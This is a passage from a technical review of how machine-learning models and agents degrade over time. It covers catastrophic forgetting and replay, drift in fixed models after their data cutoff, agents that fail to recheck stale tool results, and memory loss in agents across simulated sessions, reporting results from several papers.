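A model that can generate data can supply its own examples of earlier tasks. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) describes this "generative replay" as surprisingly efficient on toy problems. It suits language models especially well because they can already produce text like their training text. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of their small model before each new task and had it write examples of the earlier ones. With those examples mixed into the training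 data, the model learned all four tasks without forgetting any.

They then taught Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model wrote passages resembling its original training data, including a medical abstract, a fairy tale and some Python code. During the new training, Marek and colleagues penalised any change in its predictions on such passages:

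$$L_{total} = L_{new} + \lambda L_{replay}$$

Here $L_{new}$ is the error on Verilog, $L_{replay}$ is the KL divergence from the original model on the replayed text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding this penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three knowledge tests. Ordinary training on text collected for a different model caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because that text was new to the Llama model.

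Replay fails when the network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues compared two models of 6 million parameters, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. With replay, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers often train small models for a very long time because small models are cheap to run, so those models may be the hardest to update without losing existing skills.

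The same experiments show that the number of updates is an incomplete measure of use, because fewer, larger updates can cause more forgetting than many small ones. At a lower learning rate, a model needed proportionally more steps to learn Spanish equally well but forgot less English, although this benefit levelled off.

### Sleep-like replay during idle time

Idle time can restore a lost skill if the system uses it for the right kind of training. In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) added offline phases in which a network received noise instead of training examples. During these phases, a Hebbian rule adjusted the weight of each connection according to the activity of the two units it joined. The noise triggered activity patterns from earlier tasks, and the network recovered tasks it would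 otherwise have forgotten.

The network had no old examples to learn from during this phase, so traces of the earlier tasks must have survived in its weights. The two-weight network likewise still gives half the right answer to A after learning B. But the recovery comes from updates, so a network that is switched off recovers nothing. The effect of updates also depends on the learning rule, since an adaptive controller that keeps updating on noise in a quiet period can lose a good estimate.

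The idea of mixing old and new tasks comes from research on the brain. According to *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, researchers first saw it as an approximation of what the brain might do during sleep.

### Penalties on changing important weights

An operator who can't keep or generate old examples can instead protect the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the new task's error:

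$$L = L_{new} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(w_k-\tilde w_k)^2$$

Here $\tilde w_k$ is a weight's value after the old task and $F_k$ estimates how sensitive the old answers are to that weight. In the two-weight network, the answer to A depends only on $w_1$, so $F = (1, 0)$. The penalty then holds $w_1$ at 1 and leaves $w_2$ free to move to −1. These weights solve both tasks, and the new training needs no examples of A to reach them.

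Calculating $F_k$ for a large model takes a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues instead assume that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task matter most for that task, and they penalise further changes to those weights. With this penalty, average accuracy in the five-task sequence fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, and average accuracy ended at 56.2%.

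The form of the penalty also mattered. When Luo and colleagues squared the changes, as elastic weight consolidation does, final accuracy was only 57.4%. They think many tiny changes added up, because a squared penalty is close to zero for each one. A penalty that grew in direct proportion to each change worked better.

Restricting training to a small part of the model can also limit the loss of older skills. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added a table of memory entries to a half-billion-parameter model and updated only the entries that each training batch used most. The model gained 2.5 points on medical exam questions and stayed within about one point of its original scores on two tests of older abilities. Training the whole model gave a larger gain but clearly changed both older scores.

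### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new tasks. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, which is worse performance on old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by testing each network on what it had just learned.

Researchers divided ImageNet's thousand categories into pairs and trained a network to distinguish the two categories in each pair, one pair after another. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well. It reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, depending on the learning rate.

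In another experiment, the researchers gave a deeper network five new image categories at a time until it had a hundred, and kept training it on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Learning can break down even when the environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, keeping the friction between its feet and the floor constant. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they almost never produced any output.

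Weight decay reduced the loss of plasticity in many of these experiments, even though it also shrinks unused weights. In the robot experiment, however, it made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking. The most reliable method was continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. A unit needed only for an old skill could look unused while that skill is not in use, so this method might speed up forgetting, which the image experiments were not designed to test.

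### Drift without loss of function

Weights can keep changing without affecting performance. For example, a network with one hidden unit might compute $y = b\,a\,x$ and be trained to output 1 when $x$ is 1. The weights $a = b = 1$ solve the task, and so do $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. Training on random samples of data makes each update slightly noisy. Later updates correct noise that moves $ab$ away from 1, but they don't reverse changes to $a$ and $b$ that keep their product at 1, because the error stays at zero.

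*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a lasting change in how a network represents a task, with no change in performance. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) analyzed this drift mathematically in simple two-layer networks. In these networks, weight changes that affect the answer fluctuate within limits, while those that don't accumulate as a random walk, so four times as many updates typically move the weights about twice as far. The representation of an input drifts more slowly if the input appears often. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) reports common features of this drift across different kinds of network.

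Two saved copies of such a network could have very different weights and still give the same answers, so a change in the weights does not by itself show that the network has lost anything. Other software may still fail if it reads the hidden values directly. In the one-unit network, a program that expects the hidden value to be 1 will go wrong when that value becomes 2, even though the final answer is the same.

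### Deployed systems that keep training

Some recommendation services update their weights while people use them. ByteDance built one such system, Monolith, to learn from customers' reactions in real time. Recommenders of this kind keep an embedding, a list of learned numbers, for each user and item. To save memory, Monolith can delete the embedding of a user or item that has not appeared for some time (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022).

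The entry is lost when it has gone unused for too long, even if the rest of the system is busy. Someone who returns after the deadline starts again as a new user. Keeping the entry might not preserve good recommendations, because the layers that use it keep training and may no longer respond to the old numbers in the same way.

Nobody seems to have published a count of deployed language models that update their weights in service. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers freeze the weights of large language models before release, and Shenfeld and colleagues in 2025 called current models "largely static once deployed". These are general descriptions, and companies may run private systems that do update their weights. With a frozen model, forgetting happens while the developer trains the next version, so users would notice a sudden change when the update arrives.

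## Tests across time: fixed models and old context in a changing world

A model can become less accurate even when its weights stay the same, because language, customers and facts change after its training data cutoff. This kind of aging starts at the cutoff, whether or not anyone uses the model.

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, written for radiologists, distinguishes changes in the inputs (covariate shift), in how often each outcome occurs (prior probability shift) and in the relationship between inputs and outcomes (concept drift). In a hospital, patients may get older, an epidemic may make a disease more common, or doctors may change what they count as a sign of it.

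A fixed model can lose almost all its predictive value as the world changes. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to a STAT News investigation, used public hospital records to build replicas of two companies' models for predicting sepsis. It scored each replica by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not; guessing scores 0.5. In the worst case, the AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. Only some of the replicas declined, and none was the commercial product itself.

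### The cost of old training data

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured this effect on eight language tasks. For each task, they trained copies of GPT-2 on labelled examples from different periods, using the same number from each period, and tested all the copies on the same texts. One task was to identify whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat from a single tweet. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the first and last years.

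| Tweets tested | Model trained on 2015 | Model trained on 2020 | Loss from the wrong year | Loss per year of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 45.8 | 45.6 | 9.1 |
| 2020 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 29.6 | 5.9 |

A coin toss would score about 50, so a five-year gap made the classifier useless. The model trained on 2020 data did just as badly on tweets from 2015.

To summarise such results, Luu and colleagues define a temporal degradation score. Let $S_{t'\to t}$ be the score of a model trained on period $t'$ and tested on period $t$. They first compute

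$$D(t'\to t) = -\left(S_{t'\to t}-S_{t\to t}\right)\times\mathrm{sign}(t'-t)$$

$D$ compares each model with the one trained on the test period itself. The sign term makes $D$ negative for models trained on earlier data and positive for models trained on later data, so a steady loss in both directions gives a rising straight line. The score for each test period is the slope of the best-fitting line, and the final score is the average of those slopes. With only the two years in the table, the average is 7.5 points per year. Luu and colleagues got 7.72 using all the training years.

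The other tasks lost much less. The score was 5.46 for recognising which of three news organisations published an article, 1.38 for summarising news and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. Deciding whether a name belonged to a person, place or organisation also used tweets, but lost only 0.96 points per year. Part of the difference comes from a change in which politicians' tweets were in the data. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the reverse was true.

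### Time-split and control training sets

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) asked whether ordinary tests overstate how well language models will perform in service. Developers often split their data at random, which can hide a decline over time, as it did with the gas sensors.

The researchers trained two copies of a 287-million-parameter model and measured their perplexity on the same documents from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The time-split copy was trained on text from no later than September 2017. The control copy was trained on the same amount of text, including other documents from 2018 and 2019.

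| Text | Control | Time-split | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap between the copies widened as the test documents got further from 2017. Lazaridou and colleagues tracked this gap instead of the time-split copy's own perplexity because some months have longer articles, which raise perplexity for both copies. Only 6.3% of the control copy's training text came from the test years in the first news collection, compared with 34.8% in the larger collection, which may be why the larger one showed a bigger effect.

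The time-split copy had the most trouble with names, numbers and words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent in a 2018 poisoning. Its perplexity on such words was 110, against 22 for all words. The first time a new word appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still in the model's context and 2,719 if it no longer was. A model can therefore predict a word that its weights hardly represent, as long as the word is already in its context.

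A larger model, with 448 million parameters, had about 5.5% lower perplexity but degraded no more slowly over time, and by late 2019 the smaller control model performed better.

Later work found the same dependence on subject matter. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of openly available language models on text from before and after each model's release. The models gradually got worse at predicting BBC news but stayed about the same on new Wikipedia articles. Another model, used to classify samples of the text, labelled 92% of the BBC material as recent and 98% of the Wikipedia material as historical. A new article on a historical subject, such as medieval India, is no harder for an old model to predict than one written five years ago.

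The models even became much more accurate on scientific abstracts from around March 2024, although their weights were fixed. The researchers suspect that scientists had started writing more like language models.

### Whether a given model deteriorates

An operator may want to know whether a deployed model's accuracy will fall, or how much a newly trained model would improve on it. The experiments by Luu and colleagues address only the second question. On 2020 tweets, a model trained on 2015 tweets scored 29.6 points lower than one trained on 2020 tweets. The 2015 model's own score fell by 43.0 points between 2015 and 2020, because the later tweets were also harder. Even the model trained on 2020 tweets scored 13.4 points lower on them than the 2015 model had scored on tweets from 2015.

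Luu and colleagues kept the test period fixed precisely to exclude such differences in difficulty. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, object that this design cannot support any conclusion about deterioration, because it never follows one model forward. They varied both dates and calculated two scores. If $M_i^j$ is the result of a model trained on period $i$ and tested on period $j$, deterioration averages the changes

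$$M_i^{j+1}-M_i^j$$

as the test period moves forward, and adaptation averages

$$M_{i+1}^j-M_i^j$$

as the training period does. The table shows their results with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

| Task and years | Old model, first later period | Same model, last period | Newly trained model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capital letters, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
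| Judging product reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Sorting newspaper articles by subject, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

New training data helped on every task, but the old model declined on only two of the four. On tweets its score rose by ten points although its weights had not changed, apparently because the 2019 tweets were easier. Every model scored between 77.8 and 80.0 on them, whichever year it had trained on. An operator who watched only the live score would have concluded that the old model was getting better, although a new one would have scored higher.

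Agarwal and Nenkova chose tasks whose correct answers don't change with time, such as identifying names in tweets. Their results therefore don't show that models stay accurate on factual questions whose answers do change, such as "Who is the prime minister?" RoBERTa was also trained on general text from as late as 2019, which might have protected it from getting worse. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that this explains the pattern, because older word representations, made before the last reviews appeared, did not get worse on those reviews either. Networks that started from random values, with no general training, deteriorated far more, and their score on newspaper articles fell from 59.7 to 48.0.

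### The claim that 91% of models degrade

The most quoted figure on this subject comes from a study that followed fixed models forward in time. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (*Scientific Reports*, 2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard methods (a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) on each of 32 datasets, for a total of 128 pairs of method and dataset. Two datasets covered weather in Basel, four delays at hospital clinics, 15 flight delays at US airports and 11 share prices.

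They then simulated deployment at thousands of random dates. Each time, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it again some days, months or years later, without retraining. They measured the change as the ratio of the later error to the error at the time of training:

$$E_{rel}(dT)=\frac{MSE(t_0+dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

Here $t_0$ is the deployment date, $dT$ is the model's age, and $MSE$ is the mean squared error. Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

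That count comes from simulated deployments, not a sample of systems in service. None of them used a language model, and nobody monitored or repaired them as an operator might. The researchers picked datasets with several years of complete records and no abrupt changes, and kept only pairs that predicted well at the start. The pairs also overlap heavily, because four methods used each dataset and a storm or a market crash can affect many airports or stocks at once. A different mix of industries could have produced a quite different percentage.

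The percentage also doesn't show how much worse the models became. Vela and colleagues describe errors that grew slowly, jumped after a long stable period, or became more variable while the median stayed low. For share prices, the ratio can rise even if a model is as good as before, unless the analyst rescales the prices first. A typical error of 1% gives a squared error of 1 on a $100 share and 4 on a $200 share.

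The study supports the claim that ordinary prediction models often get worse without retraining, even when the data look stable. Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software, extends the result beyond what the study supports, to machine-learning models in general.

Vela and colleagues go further and call this ageing a separate phenomenon that data drift cannot fully explain. Their evidence is that on one dataset the neural network began to fail after a year while the linear model stayed accurate. But both models were fixed after training, so neither could get worse unless the later data differed. The comparison shows that two models can react very differently to the same change, and that an operator can't predict the damage from the data alone.

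### Retraining, newer text and search

Newer data help most when they contain what has changed. Luu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to identify politicians' parties from their tweets, using labelled tweets from 2015. Extra training beforehand on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised its score on 2020 tweets only from 48.4 to 50.8. Using labelled tweets from 2020 instead, without the extra training, raised the score to 78.0. The unlabelled tweets showed which words politicians were using in 2020 but not which party was using them.

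New human labels are expensive, so Agarwal and Nenkova had an old model label newer texts and then trained on those labels. This helped consistently, and for finding names in tweets it worked better than new human labels. Replacing the underlying model can help even more. A system built on word representations from 2014 scored 54.1 on the 2019 tweets when trained with labels from 2014 and 63.0 with labels from 2018, while RoBERTa scored 77.8 with the 2014 labels.

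Lazaridou and colleagues updated the weights continually, taking a few small training steps on each new document as it arrived. This lowered perplexity on scientific abstracts from 23.07 to 20.98, better than the control, but closed only about a fifth of the gap on the two news collections. The updates also caused catastrophic forgetting of older text.

The other option is to leave the weights unchanged and put current text in the context. Lazaridou and colleagues tested models with and without such text. Without it, a model had to name the holders of various government posts in 2019, and its accuracy was substantially lower the earlier its training text ended. With it, models answered questions about news articles from 2009 that were included in the context. A model whose training text ended in 2008 did exactly as well as one whose training text ran to the end of 2009.

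A search tool works on the same principle, which is why current assistants can discuss events later than their training data. The article test was easier, however, because the researchers supplied the right text every time. An assistant with a search tool has to decide to search, find a reliable page and use it even when it conflicts with what the assistant learned in training.

### An outdated model, outdated context and a failure to check

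Suppose a traveller asks an assistant about a hotel on Friday, and the assistant's booking tool shows two free rooms. On Monday she returns and asks the assistant to confirm that rooms are available. Its answer can be wrong for different reasons, which need different fixes.

| Problem | Example | When the clock starts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated model | The hotel changed its name after the training data ended | End of the training data | Newer training, or a search |
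| Outdated context | The conversation still contains Friday's two rooms | When the tool returned the result | Call the tool again |
| Failure to check | The assistant could call the tool but repeats Friday's answer | No clock | Better training, or a rule in the harness |

A newly released model following an auction can have outdated context within seconds, while an old model that has just run a search can have up-to-date context. Outdated context also differs from a superseded fact in a memory store, where both the old and new versions may be on record.

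An assistant that fails to check whether old context is still current would have the same flaw on its first day in service, so the flaw isn't a form of ageing. A weekend between messages only exposes it. Unless the harness supplies the time, the model receives Monday's question as though it came straight after Friday's answer.

### TicToc: when should an agent check again?

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built the closest test of such a gap. Their dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to hotel bookings and live share trading. Each conversation includes an earlier tool result and ends with a question that the agent could answer from that result if it still holds. The user might ask the agent to compare two items it looked up earlier, or to try again after a booking failed. The agent must answer directly or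 call the tool again.

The researchers had one language model write the conversations and another screen them, then checked the remaining ones by hand. This left 1,864 conversations, each in three versions that differ only in the time before the last question. The gaps depend on how fast the information changes. On average, they were:

| Information | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
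| Changes slowly, such as baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes from time to time, such as hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Changes quickly, such as share prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each version. Cheng and colleagues discarded versions that left the judges unsure or divided, keeping 3,016 of the 5,592, so the test consists of cases where most people find the answer fairly clear.

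They scored 18 models by the normalised alignment rate:

$$NAR=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The first fraction is how often the model tried to check when a check was needed. The second is how often it answered at once when no check was needed. Suppose people want a check in 100 conversations and a direct answer in 200. A model that checks in 60 of the 100 and answers directly in 140 of the 200 scores the average of 60% and 70%, which is 65%. A model that never checks agrees with people in two-thirds of the conversations but scores only 50%, because it gets 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

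Without timestamps, most models scored close to 50%, and the best scored just over 55%. The design almost guarantees this, because the three versions of a conversation are then identical and the model can't tell a gap of three minutes from one of three months. Even when every message carried its date and time, no model exceeded 65%. Most models checked more often with timestamps, including in cases where people thought a check was unnecessary. The timestamps seem to have made them more cautious in general but not much better at judging when caution was needed.

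Arithmetic does not seem to be the obstacle, because most models did no better when the researchers stated the gap outright, as in "2 minutes passed", and the rest gained at most four points. Letting models reason before they answered also made little difference. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. The smaller Qwen3 models also did not always follow their own reasoning. In a quarter of its responses, the 1.7-billion-parameter version concluded that it should answer directly but then called the tool.

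The models called tools more often in conversations with more turns, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps. The models may be using the number of turns as a rough sign of how old the information is. That would fail after a weekend without messages, when time has passed but no turns have been added.

The human judges saw the three time gaps for each conversation together, which drew their attention to time, whereas the models saw one version at a time. The judgements also measure what people prefer, not whether the hotel's rooms had sold out. The newest models tested, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, date from around spring 2025, so later ones may do better.

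### What prompting and further training change

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect on TicToc scores. A longer prompt with worked examples of when to check and when not to helped o3 and o4-mini substantially but made little difference for most other models. People writing instructions for agents therefore can't assume that "remember to check for changes" will be enough.

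Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more probable. They trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26. The models had not seen those 26 in training, so they had learned something about elapsed time that carried over from one subject to another, although the same process generated all the conversations.

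*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) found an even larger effect of training on a simpler problem. The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter model short descriptions of situations, each with four possible actions. For example, if a stored result stays valid for an hour and two hours have passed, the right action is to refresh it. Other items dealt with background jobs, deadlines, idle sessions, or several of these at once. The answer always followed from a fixed rule, so the model didn't have to judge how fast the world changes.

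Without training, the model chose correctly in 37% of cases, and adding the elapsed time to the prompt made no difference. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights on prompts that included the elapsed time, and accuracy rose to 98.9%.

Siavoshian and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model could receive the time through a separate channel, which users can't see or alter. Their method converts the elapsed seconds into a list of numbers and uses those to adjust the model's internal values:

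$$h' = h+\alpha\odot(\gamma\odot h+\beta)$$

Here $h$ holds the values at one layer, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the elapsed time, and $\alpha$ is a learned setting that controls the size of the adjustment. This method reached 93.1% accuracy, less than the trained model with written timestamps. When the researchers swapped in the time from a different example, accuracy fell to 33%. When the wrong time implied a different one of the four actions, the model took that action about nine times in ten.

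Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary program code for simple expiry rules, since it scored 100% on their test. A harness could attach a lifetime to each tool result and call the tool again when that result expires, without involving the model. Somebody would still have to choose the lifetimes, which differ widely between a baggage rule and an auction price. The trained model did not reliably generalize to an unfamiliar kind of rule. Its training included usage quotas only in combination with other constraints, and when a question concerned a quota alone, the hidden-time version was right only 51% of the time.

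## Simulated deployments: how agents' memory fails over many sessions

An agent's memory can become less reliable even when none of its records is out of date, because each session adds material that competes with or displaces older records. Researchers usually study this by simulating weeks or months of service in a few hours.

### One client's budget through four stages

Suppose a consultant tells her assistant in session 3 that her client Halden has a budget of €40,000. In session 20, she says Halden has raised it to €55,000. In session 50, after mentioning the budgets of a dozen other clients, she asks how much Halden can spend.

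The harness has to select what to keep in memory before the user asks the questions that will depend on it. It can save whole conversations, or use a model to extract short notes or to rewrite a running summary after each session. If the saved note is only "the budget is now €55,000", a later search for the client's name won't find it.

Records should not change just from being stored. But if a system keeps rewriting its records and an operator assigns a different model to maintain them, the new model can alter or delete old ones.

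Retrieval determines which records enter the context. A common method represents the question and each record as embeddings, $q$ and $m$, and ranks the records by

$$\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Every record about a client's budget resembles the question, so Halden's new figure competes with the old one and with a dozen others. If the search returns ten records, the right one may rank eleventh.

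The model then has to use what it receives. Given both of Halden's figures, it must work out which is later.

### How AgingBench works

*Your Agents Are Aging Too*, by Zhu and colleagues, introduces AgingBench, which measures how an agent's answers change as sessions accumulate. Its six scenarios are a researcher's assistant, a lifestyle assistant, a record of project decisions, a software planner, a personal notebook, and an assistant for travel, shopping and email.

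A program plants facts in ordinary conversations of roughly 1,700 to 2,000 words. The main timelines run for 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, and others run for 200 sessions. The facts appear in the first eight sessions. Later sessions add similar facts that could be confused with them, such as a cousin's library card number alongside the user's own. Some details change repeatedly, and similar details that never change serve as controls.

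At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers the same questions about the planted facts, along with questions that require a current value, a count or a chain of several facts. Answering does not alter its memory. A program, rather than a language model, scores each answer against a key and accepts at most two extra words. When Zhu and colleagues gave a strong model the entire history, it answered 99% of the questions correctly. Their audit flagged 3.7% of the questions as flawed.

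They tested ten memory systems in three families. Two, plain retrieval and HippoRAG 2, store passages and search them. Plain retrieval keeps every exchange word for word. Three systems put the whole memory in the context: a notebook that the model edits, a summary that it rewrites after every session, and a "consolidating" design that keeps the latest session in full and summarises the rest. In the other five (A-Mem, MemoryOS, LightMem, SimpleMem and Mem0), a model turns conversations into short records, which the agent later searches.

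### Four ways of ageing

AgingBench divides the failures into four mechanisms and gives each its own measure. Compression is the loss of facts as a model writes and rewrites the memory. Let $m_f(s)$ be 1 if the value of fact $f$ is still in memory at session $s$ and 0 if it is not. For a set of facts $F$, the compression loss is

$$1-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F} m_f(50)$$

Interference happens when the right fact is still in memory but similar material keeps the agent from using it. It is measured by the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50, counting only facts that are in memory at the time. A revision failure is an answer that gives an outdated value, such as Halden's €40,000. It is measured by the share of changed details for which the agent gives an outdated value at session 50.

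Maintenance covers damage from something an operator does to the system. In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the memory at session 30 and compared the result with an identical run without the replacement:

$$\frac{1}{|F_8|}\sum_{f\in F_8}\left(m_f^{\text{same}}(50)-m_f^{\text{replaced}}(50)\right)$$

$F_8$ contains the facts in memory at session 8. A negative result means the replacement saved facts the old model would have lost.

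The table gives these losses as percentages for six of the systems. In each cell, the first number is for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the second is for the newer GPT-6 Luna. In the last column, each model built the memory before the other took over.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% | 57% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
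| MemoryOS | 0% / 0% | 35% / 22% | 87% / 85% | 0% / 0% |
| SimpleMem | 8% / 0% | 29% / 11% | 43% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
| Notebook | 76% / 9% | 17% / 3% | 50% / 6% | −21% / 18% |
| Summary | 88% / 56% | 15% / 21% | 56% / 13% | −3% / 24% |
| Consolidating | 88% / 97% | 16% / 17% | 19% / 4% | 7% / −1% |

Plain retrieval keeps everything in storage, yet its accuracy on the planted facts fell by 37 points. The agent seldom said it didn't know and increasingly gave another person's value, so a user reading its replies would see no sign of the errors. But the instructions asked for only a name or number, which probably discouraged it from admitting ignorance.

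The consolidating design rarely gave an outdated value, but by session 50 it had lost nearly all of the facts that never changed, a failure that a low rate of outdated values can obscure.

### How often a fact changes

The high revision losses come from details that changed very often. In the 50-session timelines, each changed detail had 24 versions, far more than most client budgets would have. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of versions in 200-session timelines, using GPT-6 Luna. The table compares plain retrieval with an agent that had the whole history in its context.

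| Versions | Plain retrieval: current value | Plain retrieval: number of versions | Whole history: current value | Whole history: number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 69% | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 46% | 97% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 0% | 94% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 0% | 83% | 6% |

Plain retrieval handled up to ten versions of a value well and began to fail once there were more versions than a single search could return. A budget revised once should therefore cause little trouble unless other clients' budgets take its place in the search results. Counting how many times a value had changed was much harder, even when the whole history was visible. A harness could avoid that problem by updating a counter at each change.

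### Losing facts while rewriting memory

The lifestyle scenario gives an example of how a summary loses information. In session 4, the user mentions being loyal to a skincare brand, VelvetEssence, and never brings it up again. GPT-6 Luna kept the brand in its summary through session 30, but it was gone by session 35. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The harness limited the summary to about 2% of the length of the history and, if a second attempt was still too long, cut off the end.

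GPT-4o mini lost the same fact from its notebook more abruptly. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. The notes it wrote afterwards covered only later sessions. When asked for the user's favourite brand, the agent named one that a roommate liked. The same kind of rewriting can also remove a safety rule.

Changing the model can also destroy facts that the old one had kept. When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook that GPT-6 Luna had built, an extra 18% of the stored facts disappeared. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, it saved 21% that GPT-4o mini would otherwise have lost.

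A newer model can lose more facts from memory than an older one. With Anthropic's small models, the consolidating design lost 30% of its facts under Claude Haiku 4.5 and 88% under the newer Haiku 5.5. When the newer model replaced the older one at session 30, the design lost an extra 64% of the facts. An operator could make that change as a routine upgrade and see no immediate fault in the replies.

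These effects varied a lot between timelines. When GPT-6 Luna built the summary, the average maintenance loss was 24%, with a standard deviation of 50 points over 18 timelines, so in some timelines the replacement did no harm or even helped. The results for Haiku 4.5 come from only two timelines per scenario.

Another design trains memories into the model's weights instead of keeping a separate store. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that one such method answered 59.9% of questions correctly at age 0 on the benchmark's scale and 32.4% at age 80. Wrong answers rose from 33.0% to 54.7%, and failures to answer from 7.1% to 12.9%. Age 80 had about a quarter as many questions as age 0, so the two groups may have differed in difficulty. MemOS, which the paper compares with the weight-based method, was about equally accurate at every age.

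### Finding the stage that failed

To find out where a wrong answer comes from, Zhu and colleagues replace one part of the system at a time with a perfect substitute and ask the same question again. They start with the system as deployed, which has accuracy $A_1$. Next they replace its search with one that always returns the relevant records from its own store, giving $A_2$. Finally they supply the relevant passages from the original conversations, giving $A_3$. The errors then divide into

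$$\text{retrieval}=A_2-A_1,\qquad \text{writing}=A_3-A_2,\qquad \text{use}=1-A_3$$

If an assistant answers 60% of questions correctly as deployed, 85% when given the right stored records and 97% when given the original passages, then 25 points of its error come from retrieval, 12 from writing to memory and 3 from using the information. The substituted records and passages also include rival and outdated values without marking which is right, so the model still has to choose. When the whole memory is already in the context, there is no search to replace, so the researchers check whether the answer appears in the memory text.

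In one test, the user's budgeting app worked with ZephyrBank and a friend's app worked with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven systems wrongly answered StarlingBank. Better retrieval corrected the answer for three of them (plain retrieval, LightMem and MemoryOS). The other three needed to store clearer notes. Mem0, for example, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank", and no search could recover what "it" referred to.

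GPT-6 Luna failed on only 2–3% of questions at session 50 when given clean evidence. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the same evidence into the material each system normally supplied, the error rate stayed at 2% for plain retrieval but reached 14% for the consolidating design and 20% for Mem0. These error rates show where a repair would help, but they do not treat them as an exact breakdown of the causes.

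### What a stronger model repairs

Upgrading the model helps only with the work that the model does. The table shows accuracy on the planted facts at session 50.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Notebook | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Plain retrieval | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Consolidating | 7% | 2% | 8% |

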